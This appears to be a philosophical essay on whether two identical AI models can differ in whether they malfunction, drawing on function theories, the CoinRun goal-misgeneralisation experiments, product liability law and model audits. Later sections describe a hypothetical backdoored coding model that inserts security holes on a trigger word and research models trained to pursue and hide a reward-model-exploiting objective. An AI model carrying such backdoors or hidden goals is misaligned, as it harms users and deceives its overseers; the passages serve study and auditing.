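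Conley (2025), in *Functions and History*, replies that Garson has misread both Boorse and Cummins. Boorse counts any contribution to a goal as a function, and he defines goals without reference to history, as states that a system tends to reach from many starting points. He uses typicality only to explain what makes a function *normal*. Conley points out that we could also speak of a normal philosopher without making "philosopher" a historical term.

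Conley also finds Garson's two demands ambiguous. If a definition of function must itself explain malfunction, they beg the question, because Cummins, Boorse and Davies all deny that it should. If the explanation can also draw on other ideas, such as what is typical or what people expect, theories that define function without history can meet them. Conley concedes that history may still be needed somewhere in the full explanation.

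This reply seems right about function, but it does little to support the view that duplicates must malfunction together. If what counts as "normal" depends on history but function does not, two duplicates can have all the same functions, and one can still malfunction while the other does not because their histories differ.

Garson accepts that one theory avoids history entirely. Nanay (2014), in *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, proposes that a part has the function of doing something if doing it would help the organism survive and reproduce in situations fairly close to the actual one. Swampman's heart has the function of pumping because pumping would help him, and it malfunctions if it stops. Nanay adds that the historical theory is circular if we define kinds such as "heart" by their function, because it assigns functions by looking at earlier things of the same kind.

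Garson objects that, on Nanay's theory, malfunctions are everywhere. He imagines a geneticist who counts a situation as close if a single mutation has changed her genome. In some of these situations she resists malaria or sees extra colours, so her actual body would be dysfunctional because it doesn't. The problem is at least as great for AI models. Training works by finding small changes to the weights that would improve the model, so unless no such improvements are left, there is nearly always a close situation in which the model does better. Applying the theory to AI models also requires a standard of "better" to replace survival and reproduction. If that standard were usefulness to an owner, for example, duplicates with different owners could again differ in whether they malfunction.

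### Two notions of function

Perhaps the two sides are using different notions of function. Garson's *How to be a function pluralist* describes biologists doing this. Researchers who study zebras' stripes may want to know why zebras have them, so they use the selected-effect notion. But when Kathleen Prudic and colleagues studied the eyespots on butterflies' wings, they wanted to know how the spots help butterflies survive now. The spots draw attacks away from vital organs, and this is their function in the causal-role sense.

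Confusing the two can cause disputes. In 2012 a large research project called ENCODE announced that more than 80% of the human genome was functional, although many biologists had thought most of it was junk. Critics said the project used too loose a notion of function or mixed up two notions. Its defenders replied that both notions have a place in molecular biology.

*Function Pluralism in Biology. An Open Problem* (Davini, 2022) reports that most philosophers of biology assign the two notions of function to different fields, with selected effects belonging to evolutionary biology and causal roles to fields such as physiology. Garson rejects this division because selection also occurs within a single lifetime, for example in trial-and-error learning and in the immune system, so he expects to find both notions within the same field. This fits AI research well, since the same person may ask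 what a circuit does now and why training kept it.

On the pluralist view, duplicates share all their causal-role functions but may differ in their selected-effect functions, so the two sides can both be right about function. Whether they can both be right about malfunction depends on whether each notion of function comes with its own notion of malfunction.

Neander, who is also a pluralist, gives a reason to doubt this. Bodies vary so much that physiologists cannot describe each one separately, so they describe a system in which every part works properly. Neander thinks "properly" is best understood in terms of what selection favoured. If so, even researchers who never mention the past rely on it when they call something a malfunction, and the historical side is right about malfunction.

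Neander's argument is weaker for AI models because a description of one model is exactly true of all its duplicates, so researchers do not need an idealised model to represent them all. They still need a standard for separating a model's successes from its failures, but they often take it from the task. In the experiments on attention heads, for example, a success was a correct answer.

### Optimised by a process or optimised in structure

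The AI researcher Abram Demski draws a distinction that may be the best support for the second premise. He starts from the idea that a thing means what it has been optimised to reflect, but "optimised" can mean two things. A thing is *historically optimised* if some process, such as evolution or training, shaped it for a purpose. It is *structurally optimised* if we can predict many of its features by supposing that it suits a purpose, whether or not anything shaped it. Swampman is only structurally optimised. We can predict a great deal about his body by assuming that his organs are good at the usual biological jobs.

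Demski finds problems on both sides. If meaning requires historical optimisation, Swampman's thoughts are not about anything when he first appears. Demski could mostly accept this, since the case depends on a physical miracle, and he suggests that Swampman's brain would soon begin to optimise his thoughts anyway. The requirement could also lead to a regress. A language model gets its purpose from a training program, the program gets its purpose from people, and people get theirs from evolution, so we may need to find some original source of purpose.

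Structural optimisation avoids the regress because structures that suit a purpose can arise by chance. But it also counts accidental patterns as meaningful. Drifting gas somewhere in the universe may briefly form the symbols "1+1=2", and on this view they would mean that one plus one is two. Demski regards the choice as open and warns that his discussion is too loose for firm conclusions.

Structural optimisation could supply a standard for malfunction that depends only on a model's internal structure. Nearly everything about Swampman's heart, including its chambers, muscle and other valves, makes sense if we suppose it is for pumping blood. A leaking valve is an exception to this pattern, so we can call it a defect without knowing his past. Similarly, if billions of weights in a model suit it to translating French and one circuit garbles the verbs, we can call that circuit defective. An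 exact duplicate has the same pattern with the same exception, so by this standard both models malfunction, even if one arose by chance.

This standard can only be applied well to models with a lot of structure. A network with *w* = 2 fits doubling perfectly, and nothing about it suggests halving, so neither of the one-weight duplicates malfunctions. That may be acceptable for such a simple network, but models that are well organised for the wrong job are more troubling. If every part of a dose model suits it to pleasing the doctor who asks, then pleasing doctors is the purpose that best predicts its structure. By this standard the model works perfectly, even if the hospital bought it to recommend safe doses.

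## The view that an outside standard decides

On the third view, whether a model malfunctions depends on an outside standard, such as what its buyer bought it to do. If a hospital buys a model to recommend safe doses and it recommends dangerous ones, the hospital will conclude that the model does not work, even if the model is perfectly organised for pleasing doctors. On this view, the hospital is right. One model can therefore malfunction while its duplicate does not whenever people expect different things of them.

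On this view, the one-weight network malfunctions if its developer wanted halving, which is the natural verdict. We can reach that verdict without asking whether any update favoured halving or what similar networks usually do.

### The coin experiment

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained models to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The models received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In every training level the coin was at the right end, next to a wall, and the level ended when the character touched it. The researchers then tested the models on levels with the coin in random places.

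The model still played skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. To find out more precisely what it had learned, the researchers let the character pass through the end wall. A model that had learned to go to the wall should have stopped there. The character went through all 114 times it reached the wall, so the model seems to have learned just to move right.

Such a model still collects many coins, because they often lie in its path. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), a model trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that chose at random among three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained model may have done better only because it avoided monsters, lava and dead ends.

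Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. The model keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the character dies or gets stuck. Their formal definition has two conditions:

- the model earns little reward in the new situation, and
- its behaviour is more probable if we assume that it is pursuing some goal than if we assume that it is not, or *p*_agt(τ) > *p*_dev(τ) on average, where τ is the sequence of situations and actions.

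They checked the second condition in a small grid world where they could calculate both probabilities. A program that reliably went to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was only 0.0674 for a program that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

### Two labs with the same model

Suppose two labs run exactly the training used in this experiment and end up with duplicate models. Both reward the model for touching the coin. The first lab wants a model that fetches coins, while the second wants one that reaches the right-hand end and uses the coin only as a marker, because the coin is always at that end.

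Both labs then test their models on ten new levels with the coin somewhere else, and change the game so that touching the coin no longer ends the level. Suppose the character reaches the end in nine levels and happens to touch the coin in five. The first lab's model succeeds five times out of ten and the second lab's nine times out of ten. By the labs' own standards, the first model malfunctions and the second works well.

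The formal definition of goal misgeneralisation gives the same result. Its second condition depends on behaviour, so both duplicates meet it or neither does. The first condition depends on which reward we use to score them, and the labs would use different ones. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge this dependence in another experiment. They trained a model to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, and they call this goal misgeneralisation only if the model was meant to collect lines.

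Neither of the other two views can distinguish between the two labs' models, because the models have the same internals and were trained with the same data, rewards and updates. If selection favoured the coin and the right-hand end equally in one lab, it also did so in the other.

On the outside-standard view, misalignment is often a kind of malfunction. A critic might object that the first lab's model is merely misaligned. Google DeepMind, for example, defines misalignment partly by the developer's intent. But a model that gets stuck in the lava and a model that skilfully runs past the coin both fail at the job they were given, though in different ways.

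Oddly, this view implies that two teams could share a single model that malfunctions for one team while working properly for the other. Malfunction becomes a relation between a model and a standard, much as a two-metre plank can be too long for one shelf and the right length for another. Many people will feel that this leaves something out, since a leaking heart valve seems to be a fault whatever anyone wants from the heart. But AI models, unlike hearts, are made by people for purposes.

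### Where artefacts get their functions

Philosophers disagree about whether the function of an artefact, a thing people make for a purpose, comes from its designer, its users or both. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, distinguish the function a designer intends from the purpose a user sees in the artefact. In their view, questions about malfunction arise from gaps between the two.

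If any user could give an artefact a function, it would malfunction whenever it failed at a use someone chose for it. Floridi and colleagues give the example of a telephone used as a doorstop. If the door swings shut anyway, the telephone is not a malfunctioning doorstop, because its designer did not intend that use and it is not a common one. Common usage can also add functions that the designer did not intend. If thousands of schools used a translation model for typing practice, and developers sold it to them for that purpose, typing practice would plausibly be one of its functions.

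The standard must also specify how well a thing should perform. A cheap dart gun is not faulty just because it misses more often than a professional one. Floridi and colleagues judge it by how well we can justifiably expect guns of its type to perform. Duplicates can therefore also differ when we expect more of one than of the other. Suppose two companies offer the same language model, one as a free homework helper and the other as an expert tax adviser, and both copies get one tax calculation in fifty wrong. That error rate might be acceptable in the homework helper but a serious failure in the tax adviser.

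### Whether software can break

Floridi and colleagues nevertheless think that software cannot break the way a worn part does. They divide malfunctions into two kinds. An artefact *dysfunctions* if it does its job less reliably or less well than we can justifiably expect of its type. For example, a car's starter motor with a few missing teeth sometimes fails to start the engine. An artefact *misfunctions* if it can do its job but has an unwanted side effect that gives people a reason not to use it. For example, a camera might take good pictures but overheat.

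The side effect also has to be avoidable. An oven that scorches the kitchen floor misfunctions because other ovens don't scorch the floor. A petrol car's pollution did not count as a misfunction while all comparable cars polluted too. The paper accepts that this judgement could change as clean cars become widely available.

A worn windscreen wiper dysfunctions because it cleans less well than other wipers of its type. But every copy of a program contains the same instructions, so one copy cannot be worse than the rest unless the hardware fails. Suppose a programmer means to write a program that multiplies two numbers but writes one that adds them. Given 3 and 4, it returns 7 instead of 12. Floridi and colleagues judge each copy by what the program specifies, which is addition, so they count the mistake as the programmer's design error and not as a malfunction in any copy.

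Their one exception is that a whole type of software can misfunction, in a loose sense, if it has a side effect that comparable software lacks. Their example is a word processor that restarts whenever the user performs a certain series of steps, while a rival program does not. They trace even this problem to an error in the design or the specification.

On this account, the network that should have halved its input is like the program that should have multiplied. The network does not malfunction, but its developer chose a bad learning rate. Likewise, the first lab made a design error by always putting the coin at the right-hand end, while the second lab made no error. This account is a serious rival to the outside-standard view because it explains why only the first lab has something to fix, without implying that one of two identical models is broken.

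One difficulty is that nobody designs a model's weights the way a programmer writes instructions. The programmer who typed a plus sign put addition into the program, but the first lab never wrote "run to the right" anywhere, and its reward was correct. Langosco and colleagues stress that goal misgeneralisation can occur even if the reward is perfectly specified. We could still blame the lab's choice of levels, but with a more complicated task there may be no way to tell in advance which choice will cause trouble.

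De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't software malfunction?*, dispute the claim that every software failure is a design error. They argue that the claim assumes software is self-contained and determines how the machine behaves, and that this assumption is untenable for complex modern systems. Often there is no single answer to what failed, why, or who could have foreseen it. For instance, the language model that gave 80 different answers to one question did so mainly because of traffic on the server, and its weights never changed.

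Part of the disagreement is about what "function" means. The program that adds is working if its function is whatever its instructions specify, but it malfunctions if its function is what the programmer wanted, because it cannot do that. Either way, we need to know what the programmer wanted before we can say that anything went wrong.

### Models built to misbehave

Safety researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to misbehave, for example to test whether their methods can detect the problem. Suppose a team trains a model to write secure programs unless the request contains the word "harvest", in which case it adds a security hole. When the model adds the hole, it is doing what the team trained it to do. If it wrote a secure program instead, the team would have to fix the model.

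Then someone at the company mixes up two files and releases a copy of this model as a coding assistant. A farmer asks it for a program to plan the harvest and gets one with a security hole. The released copy malfunctions by the standard for coding assistants, while its duplicate in the lab works as intended.

This case is a problem for the historical view, which implies that the farmer's assistant is working properly. Training selected the original for adding the hole, and the copy inherits that function. The company released the copy by mistake, not because it wrote good programs, so it is hard for a defender to answer that the company later chose it to be a coding assistant.

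The coin experiment is a milder example. Langosco and colleagues wanted to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation, so they always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level during training. They call reaching the coin the "intended objective", but a model that still fetched the coin after it was moved would have spoiled the demonstration. The model that ran past the coin served the purpose of their experiment by failing at the goal they had set within the game.

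### Whose standard counts

When people hold a model to conflicting standards, one solution is to rank the standards. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, application developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within the limits set by both.

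Guo and Wolfe (2026) illustrate the ranking with an example in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. A developer instructs a model to reply with a single haiku, whatever anyone asks, and a user then asks for three romantic haiku. Under the Spec, the model should write only one because the developer's instruction ranks higher, even though the user may think the model is broken.

This ranking cannot settle every dispute, because it is OpenAI's own rule. Suppose a publisher pays for a model to help with crime novels, and the model refuses to write a violent scene because its developer's rules forbid it. If we use the developer's ranking to decide whether the model is malfunctioning, we have already taken the developer's side. A contract between the two companies could provide a more neutral standard. Without one, we should probably say that the model meets the developer's standard and fails the publisher's.

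A harder case is a thief who steals a model's weights and asks the copy to write fraudulent emails, which it refuses to do. If any user's wishes set the standard, the stolen copy malfunctions and its duplicate at the company does not. That seems wrong, for the reason illustrated by the telephone example. Neither the designer nor common usage supports the thief's use of the model.

The thief does not set the model's standard by stealing it, because he only took what someone else had made, not because his purpose is bad. A burglar who makes a lock pick does set its standard, so the pick malfunctions if it snaps in the lock, even though he made it for a crime. The maker's standard may even apply to the stolen copy. If the brakes of a stolen car fail, they malfunction, although nobody owes the thief a repair. The thief could set a new standard by training the model for fraud, but that would normally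 change its weights, so it would no longer be a duplicate.

### When someone rewrites the standard

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a revised Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company wanted models to use good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. The new version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America reports that it also drops most of the detailed guidance on style and adds guidance on how models should use context, such as earlier conversations.

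In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the old and new versions broadly similar but describes many differences in detail. In one new example, a user asks the model to order pad Thai, and the model has access to an old email in which the user told another restaurant about a severe peanut allergy. According to the Spec, the model should ask the user before placing the order, rather than ignore the allergy or tell the new restaurant about it without asking.

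Suppose a model routinely tells the restaurant without asking, and does so on both 28 and 29 October. This may have counted as good service on the 28th, when the Spec did not yet contain the example, but on the 29th the Spec classes it as a bad response. If the current document sets the standard, the model could have started to malfunction overnight without any change to its weights. Similarly, a model that never showed curiosity may have stopped malfunctioning, since Mowshowitz notes that "be curious" no longer has a section of its own.

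Other kinds of rules produce similar changes. A staircase can stop meeting the building code on the day the code changes, but few people would say that the staircase broke that day.

OpenAI has had the same difficulty measuring its models. Guo and Wolfe tested six of them on 596 short conversations, each with a note on what the Spec required. Another model graded every reply from 1 to 7, with 6 or 7 counting as compliance. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and the newer GPT-5 Thinking in 89%. Guo and Wolfe think the newer models really are better, but they expected part of the increase because the Spec had changed since the older models were trained. Grading GPT-4o against an earlier Spec as well would help separate the two causes.

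A published standard can also describe an aim instead of a model's present job. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) stated that the company's models did not yet fully reflect it, and the company said the same of the 2026 version. If every departure from the Spec were a malfunction, all of these models would have been malfunctioning since their release. It makes more sense to tie malfunction to what a company currently promises its customers than to what it hopes to achieve.

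Judging a model by the standard in force when it was trained would avoid overnight malfunctions, but it can count a model as malfunctioning even when it does exactly what the lab using it wants. Suppose the two labs in the coin example exchange their models after training. The second lab, which wants its model to reach the right-hand end, now has the one that the first lab trained to fetch coins. The models are duplicates, so each lab's new model does just what its old one did. By the standard in force at training, however, the second lab has swapped a working model for a malfunctioning one.

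Using the standard at training would also make the outside-standard view a kind of historical view, because a model's function would depend on what people wanted in the past. It would still differ from the view that functions come from selection. The two labs' wishes had no effect on any update, so selection was the same in both labs, but the models would have different functions. The choice of standard also matters for a model with random weights. Nobody trained it for anything, so it could never malfunction by the standard at training, but by the current standard it could malfunction once a hospital started using it to recommend doses.

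A compromise is to judge the model by the standard that applied when someone last put it into use. The model would then get a new standard when the labs exchange models or when a hospital adopts a random network, but not just because its developer edits a document. Product law handles the problem similarly.

### How product law treats identical goods

Courts already judge identical goods differently. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, which many US courts draw on, distinguishes manufacturing defects from design defects. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and the lack of that alternative makes it not reasonably safe.

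Suppose one factory designs its bottles with 4-millimetre glass and another with 3-millimetre glass. A fault at the first factory produces a bottle with 3-millimetre glass, identical to the second factory's bottles. Only the first factory's bottle has a manufacturing defect. If glass that thin is dangerous, the second factory's bottles may have a design defect instead.

The test for a manufacturing defect is harder to apply to AI models because it is unclear what counts as the design. If the design is the weights the developer meant to release, a copy with a corrupted weight departs from it. If the design is the training procedure, neither lab's coin model departs from it, because both labs followed it as planned. The first lab's model departs from its design only if the design includes the behaviour the lab wanted. A court could reasonably treat the unwanted behaviour as a design defect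 instead, much as Floridi and colleagues would.

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software is a product, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider how the seller presents the product, its foreseeable uses and the needs of its intended users. If a product is meant to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to do so.

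Suppose two companies sell duplicates of a model that tracks swimmers on video, one as a visitor counter and the other as a drowning alarm. Both models lose track of a child who has sunk to the bottom of the pool. The alarm is probably defective, because people rely on it to prevent this accident, but the visitor counter may not be. Neither company could defend its model by showing that it had privately expected less of it, since the test is what other people are entitled to expect.

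The Directive also requires courts to consider when the product went on the market or, if the manufacturer kept control of it afterwards, when it left the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can still supply updates has control in this sense, so the relevant moment can be much later for a model that its developer keeps updating. A product is not defective merely because a better one appears later.

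A correction published in May 2026 makes the Directive apply to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December to put it into national law, but many will probably miss the deadline. *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), a survey by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, reported in November that only Hungary and Croatia had finished, while 13 countries had made no significant progress. Ireland had not published a draft law by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although its government expected to meet the deadline.

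The previous directive, from 1985, still covers older products, and Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the two sets of rules will operate side by side for about ten years. If one company put a model on the market on 8 December and another put a duplicate on the market the next day, different rules would apply to the two models. The new directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, so it would not cover a third duplicate if a hobbyist gave it away as open-source software.

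Britain is considering a similar change. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) describes a proposal to treat software and AI systems as products. The proposal comes from the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, and is open for consultation until January 2027.

Product law shows that people can judge identical things differently without contradiction, but not that malfunction works the same way. A legal defect is a narrower idea, used to decide who must pay for harm. A coin-playing model that runs past every coin is safe, so it could malfunction without being legally defective. The Directive also separates the two ideas. If an injured person shows that an "obvious malfunction" during foreseeable use caused the damage, the court must presume that the product was defective, but the manufacturer can try to rebut this.

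### Repairing identical models

The choice of standard affects how someone would repair a model. Suppose both labs' duplicate coin models turn back for a missed coin with a probability of 0.1. The first lab wants this probability to be 1 and the second wants it to be 0. If each round of further training closes half the gap, one round raises the probability to 0.55 in the first lab and lowers it to 0.05 in the second. Each lab's correction would make the other lab's model worse.

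The first lab has some evidence about what kind of training would help. Langosco and colleagues found that models became much better at seeking the coin when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. In a separate paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), models trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. Both studies varied the levels during the models' original training, so the results do not directly show how to repair a finished model.

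*CoinRun* describes something closer to a repair. A model continued learning on levels with the coin in new places, without being told when it had earned a reward. It used a different learning method from the standard model, and it went back for the coin in a situation where the standard model stayed stuck at the end of the level.

Some repairs would suit both labs, such as stopping the character from repeatedly falling into lava, which keeps it from reaching either the coin or the right-hand end. But training the second lab's model to go back for coins would give that lab a new fault to fix.

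## What each answer implies for audits of a model's internals

An *internal audit* examines a model using only its weights, its activations (the values it computes while it runs) and its behaviour on inputs that the auditor chooses. Suppose the two labs with coin-playing models each hire an auditor to do this, without saying what the model is for. Both auditors will find that the character runs to the right and ignores the coin, but neither can tell whether this is a malfunction.

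If only one of two duplicate models malfunctions, an auditor examining their internals can only guess which one it is, even with perfect tools.

### Why the error rates add up to 1

Let *p* be the probability that an internal audit flags a particular model as malfunctioning. *p* can be anywhere between 0 and 1 because auditors choose some tests at random and a model's replies vary.

Duplicates respond with the same probabilities to every input and every intervention, so any given result of the auditor's first test is as likely for one as for the other. The auditor chooses the second test based on the first result and has no other information that differs between the models, so the same is true of the second test and every later one. The verdict depends only on these results, so *p* is the same for both.

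If exactly one of them malfunctions, the audit can go wrong in two ways:

- it misses the fault in the malfunctioning model, with probability 1 − *p*, or
- it wrongly flags the working model, with probability *p*.

The two error rates therefore always have the same sum:

(1 − p) + p = 1.

An audit that flags these weights 90% of the time misses the fault only 10% of the time, but it also raises a false alarm about the working duplicate 90% of the time. An audit that flags them 20% of the time raises fewer false alarms but misses the fault 80% of the time. In both cases the two error rates add up to 100%, as they would for someone who ignored the models and tossed a coin for each.

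Examining the duplicates side by side does not help either. Even if the auditor knows that exactly one malfunctions, no test result favours one over the other, so the auditor can only guess, with an even chance of being right.

A model's weights often contain clues about its past. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) describe a model they trained to give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. When an AI agent auditing the model had it write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed part of its training data. This is ordinarily good evidence about the model's past, because such weights don't arise by chance in practice. But a duplicate that did arise by chance would invent the same users, so an auditor could not use this clue to tell the two apart.

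### How often duplicates would differ

An audit could be useless for such pairs and still be right about most models. Call two duplicates a *mixed pair* if exactly one of them malfunctions. Suppose an audit is wrong about 2% of other models, and 1 model in 100 belongs to a mixed pair. For the models in mixed pairs, the two error rates average 50%, so the overall error rate is

0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 50% = 2.48%.

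That is hardly worse than 2%. But if 40 models in 100 belonged to mixed pairs, the overall error rate would be 21.2%.

If a proportion *q* of a larger group of duplicates malfunctions, an internal audit must on average be wrong about at least *q* or 1 − *q* of them, whichever is smaller. For example, if a developer has 1,000 copies of a model and only one malfunctions, an audit that passes them all is wrong about just one. That audit is still useless for finding the malfunctioning copy, and its error rates, 100% for missed malfunctions and 0% for false alarms, again add up to 1.

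Whether a model can malfunction while its duplicate does not depends on what counts as a malfunction. If malfunction depends only on a model's internal organisation, and the standard for good organisation also comes from inside the model, then either both duplicates malfunction or neither does. If we instead compare each model with what is typical of some group, as Boorse does with organisms, one can malfunction while the other does not.

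If a model's history determines its function, one of two identical large models could malfunction while the other does not. Such pairs are probably rare, because most large duplicates are copies and a copy usually inherits the original's function. An exception would be a copy of a publisher's translation model that a typing school makes only to generate practice texts.

If an outside standard decides whether a model malfunctions, mixed pairs, in which only one of two identical copies malfunctions, could be common, because models are often copied and people can use the copies for very different jobs. In many groups of copies, most will get the same verdict because most users want similar things. However, the few users with a different standard may have the most to lose, such as a swimming pool that uses a visitor counter as a drowning alarm.

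The low average error rate would do little to reassure that pool's manager, who wants to know about one particular model. An internal audit that passes the visitor counter is just as likely to pass the alarm. A dishonest seller could exploit this by having a model audited for an easy job and then selling copies for a harder one.

### What an auditor needs to know

On the historical view, the auditor needs trustworthy *provenance records*, evidence about a model's training history such as data, logs and saved checkpoints. Someone who knows only that a network has *w* = 2 cannot tell whether it has always doubled its input or whether a disk fault changed its weight from 0.5. An old checkpoint with *w* = 0.5 would answer the question. But checkpoints are not always enough. The two developers who reached *w* = 2 in a single update have identical checkpoints, so the auditor would also need their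 training examples. And since copying can give a model a new function, the records would have to cover why people kept and copied it.

If a model's internal organisation determines whether it is malfunctioning, complete knowledge of its internals would be enough for an auditor to tell. Training records could still save time. If a log shows that some of the French training data was corrupt, the auditor knows to look for a circuit that garbles French verbs. But if the circuit that handles French verbs works well, the model is not defective in that respect, even though some of its training data was corrupt.

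An auditor who accepts an outside standard needs to know that standard as well as the weights, and training records may not contain it. The two labs with the coin model have the same data, rewards and updates, so the auditor could read both sets of training logs without finding a difference. The auditor also needs a statement of what each lab wanted, or a contract or specification. For the drowning alarm, the decisive document might be an advertisement that the seller wrote long after training ended.

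An auditor who doesn't know a model's job can still examine its internals, describe what it does and reach a conditional verdict. For example, the auditor can report that a network with *w* = 2 doubles its input, so it fails if its job is to halve the input. That report is equally true of every duplicate, and the owner can then say what the network's job is.

The description is enough for many safety decisions, because a model can be dangerous without malfunctioning. The proof limits only verdicts that can differ between duplicates, so it does not prevent an internal audit from finding dangerous abilities or tendencies, which duplicates share.

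### Google DeepMind's definition of misalignment

A definition of misalignment from Google DeepMind shows how easy it is to conflate these views. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the company's plans for preventing severe harm from AI as capable as highly skilled people. It defines a model's behaviour as misaligned if its outputs cause harm for *intrinsic reasons* that its designers would not endorse.

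An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system "and/or its training process". Shah and colleagues give the example of a model that tends to agree with whatever the user believes. The intrinsic reasons might be that raters rewarded agreement during training, and that part of the model now infers the user's opinion, which affects the answer. If a model jokes about death but has no information that the user is at a funeral, the reason lies outside the model, and Shah and colleagues class the harm as a mistake.

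They also say that alignment is a property of the model, and that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment for specific inputs. To assess misuse and mistakes, they think one must also look at the wider setting.

These statements are hard to reconcile if a reason can lie in the training process alone. Suppose one model learned from biased ratings to flatter users, while its duplicate got the same weights by chance. If the biased ratings are themselves an intrinsic reason for the harm, only the first model has that reason, and nobody could discover this by examining its weights.

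One way to make the statements consistent is to require every intrinsic reason to leave a trace in the model. Some of Shah and colleagues' wording supports this. They say a factor counts even if the model cannot put it into words, as long as researchers could train a probe (a simple program that reads activations) to predict it. They also count rules of thumb that training has built into a system as part of what the system knows. Duplicates have the same activations and the same built-in rules, so on this reading they have the same intrinsic reasons. But the phrase about the training process then adds nothing, since any reason found there must also be in the model.

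Alternatively, "the model" could mean more than its weights. Shah and colleagues describe the specification used to design a system, which includes its reward function and training data, as a property of the model. If so, examining the model includes examining that specification. The statements are then consistent, but the examination is no longer an internal audit, and two identical sets of weights could count as different models.

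Under either reading, the definition still depends on the designers. Suppose two hospitals commission models that turn out to be duplicates, and both models soften bad news so much that some patients delay treatment. The first hospital's designers wanted a gentle model and would endorse its reasons, while the second's wanted a frank one. Both models cause the same harm for the same internal reason, but by this definition only the second is misaligned. An auditor can find that reason by examining the model's internals, but can't tell from them whether the designers would endorse it.

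This may matter little to a company that audits its own models, since it already knows what it wants. *Informed oversight*, the method that Shah and colleagues recommend, even allows for the missing standard. They say that overseers could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the system knew when it produced an output and always correctly endorsed its outputs. The first condition concerns the model and the second concerns the overseers' judgement, so examining the model is enough for someone who already has the right standard, which an outside auditor might not have.

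### A model's history as evidence

Even if a model's internal organisation determines whether it is faulty, a careful auditor will want to know where the model came from. Suppose an audit catches 80% of models with a dangerous internal flaw and wrongly flags 5% of models without one. One auditor examines a model from a developer with full training records, and experience suggests that 1% of such models are flawed. Another examines an anonymous upload, and 20% of those are flawed. If both audits come back clean, the chance that the model is flawed is about 0.2% in the first case and 5% in the second.

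To see what the auditors should conclude, imagine 10,000 models of each kind.

| | Documented models | Anonymous uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Bad models | 100 | 2,000 |
| Bad models that pass the audit | 20 | 400 |
| Good models that pass the audit | 9,405 | 7,600 |
| Share of passing models that are bad | 0.2% | 5% |

When both models get the same result from the same audit, the anonymous model is more than twenty times as likely to be bad as the other. Neither auditor has made an error. They started with different evidence about the models' training histories, and a model's training history is a good guide to its internals.

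Now suppose the auditors compare the hashes of their two files and find that they match, so they have been examining the same weights. If the models are duplicates in every other respect too, then either both have the flaw or neither does. The auditors can no longer give one model a 0.2% probability of having the flaw and the other 5%. They have to pool their evidence and settle on a single figure.

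That figure need not be halfway between 1% and 20%. If the anonymous user copied the documented model, the developer's records describe both files, and the 20% figure for anonymous uploads no longer applies. If the developer instead downloaded the anonymous model and invented the records, the 1% figure does not apply.

The two clean results together may also be stronger evidence than either alone. If the probability of a flaw starts at 20%, one clean result lowers it to 5% and a second lowers it to about 1.1%, provided the two audits' errors are independent. If both auditors used a method that cannot detect this kind of flaw, the second result adds almost nothing.

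The same reasoning applies to every *intrinsic* property, meaning one that depends only on what duplicates share, but not to historical properties. One auditor may know that people kept her copy because it translated well, while the other may know that a typing school copied his for its practice texts. Even after sharing all their evidence, they can correctly give the two copies different histories. On the historical view, malfunction depends on history, so the auditors can agree about every internal flaw and still reach different verdicts. Their verdicts can also differ on the outside-standard view if the owners want different things.

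A model's training history also affects how much a test result shows. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other instructors' tests. Perhaps the tutor has been reusing questions and the student has memorised the answers. Similarly, a model's high exam score is less impressive if records show that its training data included the answers. The same score is then less impressive for any duplicate, even one that arose by chance, because both will do equally badly on new questions.

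### The hidden-objective study

So far the auditors have had perfect tools or convenient error rates. Real auditors also miss things that are in the weights, and better methods could correct that.

The best-known test is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues published in 2025. They gave a language model the secret goal of exploiting flaws in a *reward model*, a program that scores a model's replies during training in place of human raters. They then asked four teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with the model, without telling them the goal or how the model had acquired it.

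In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) first train a model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring responses higher for including chocolate in recipes or needless decimal places. They then reward it in further training for exploiting the biases and for hiding that it does so.

Three of the four teams discovered the goal. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies. Shah and colleagues report that the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data.

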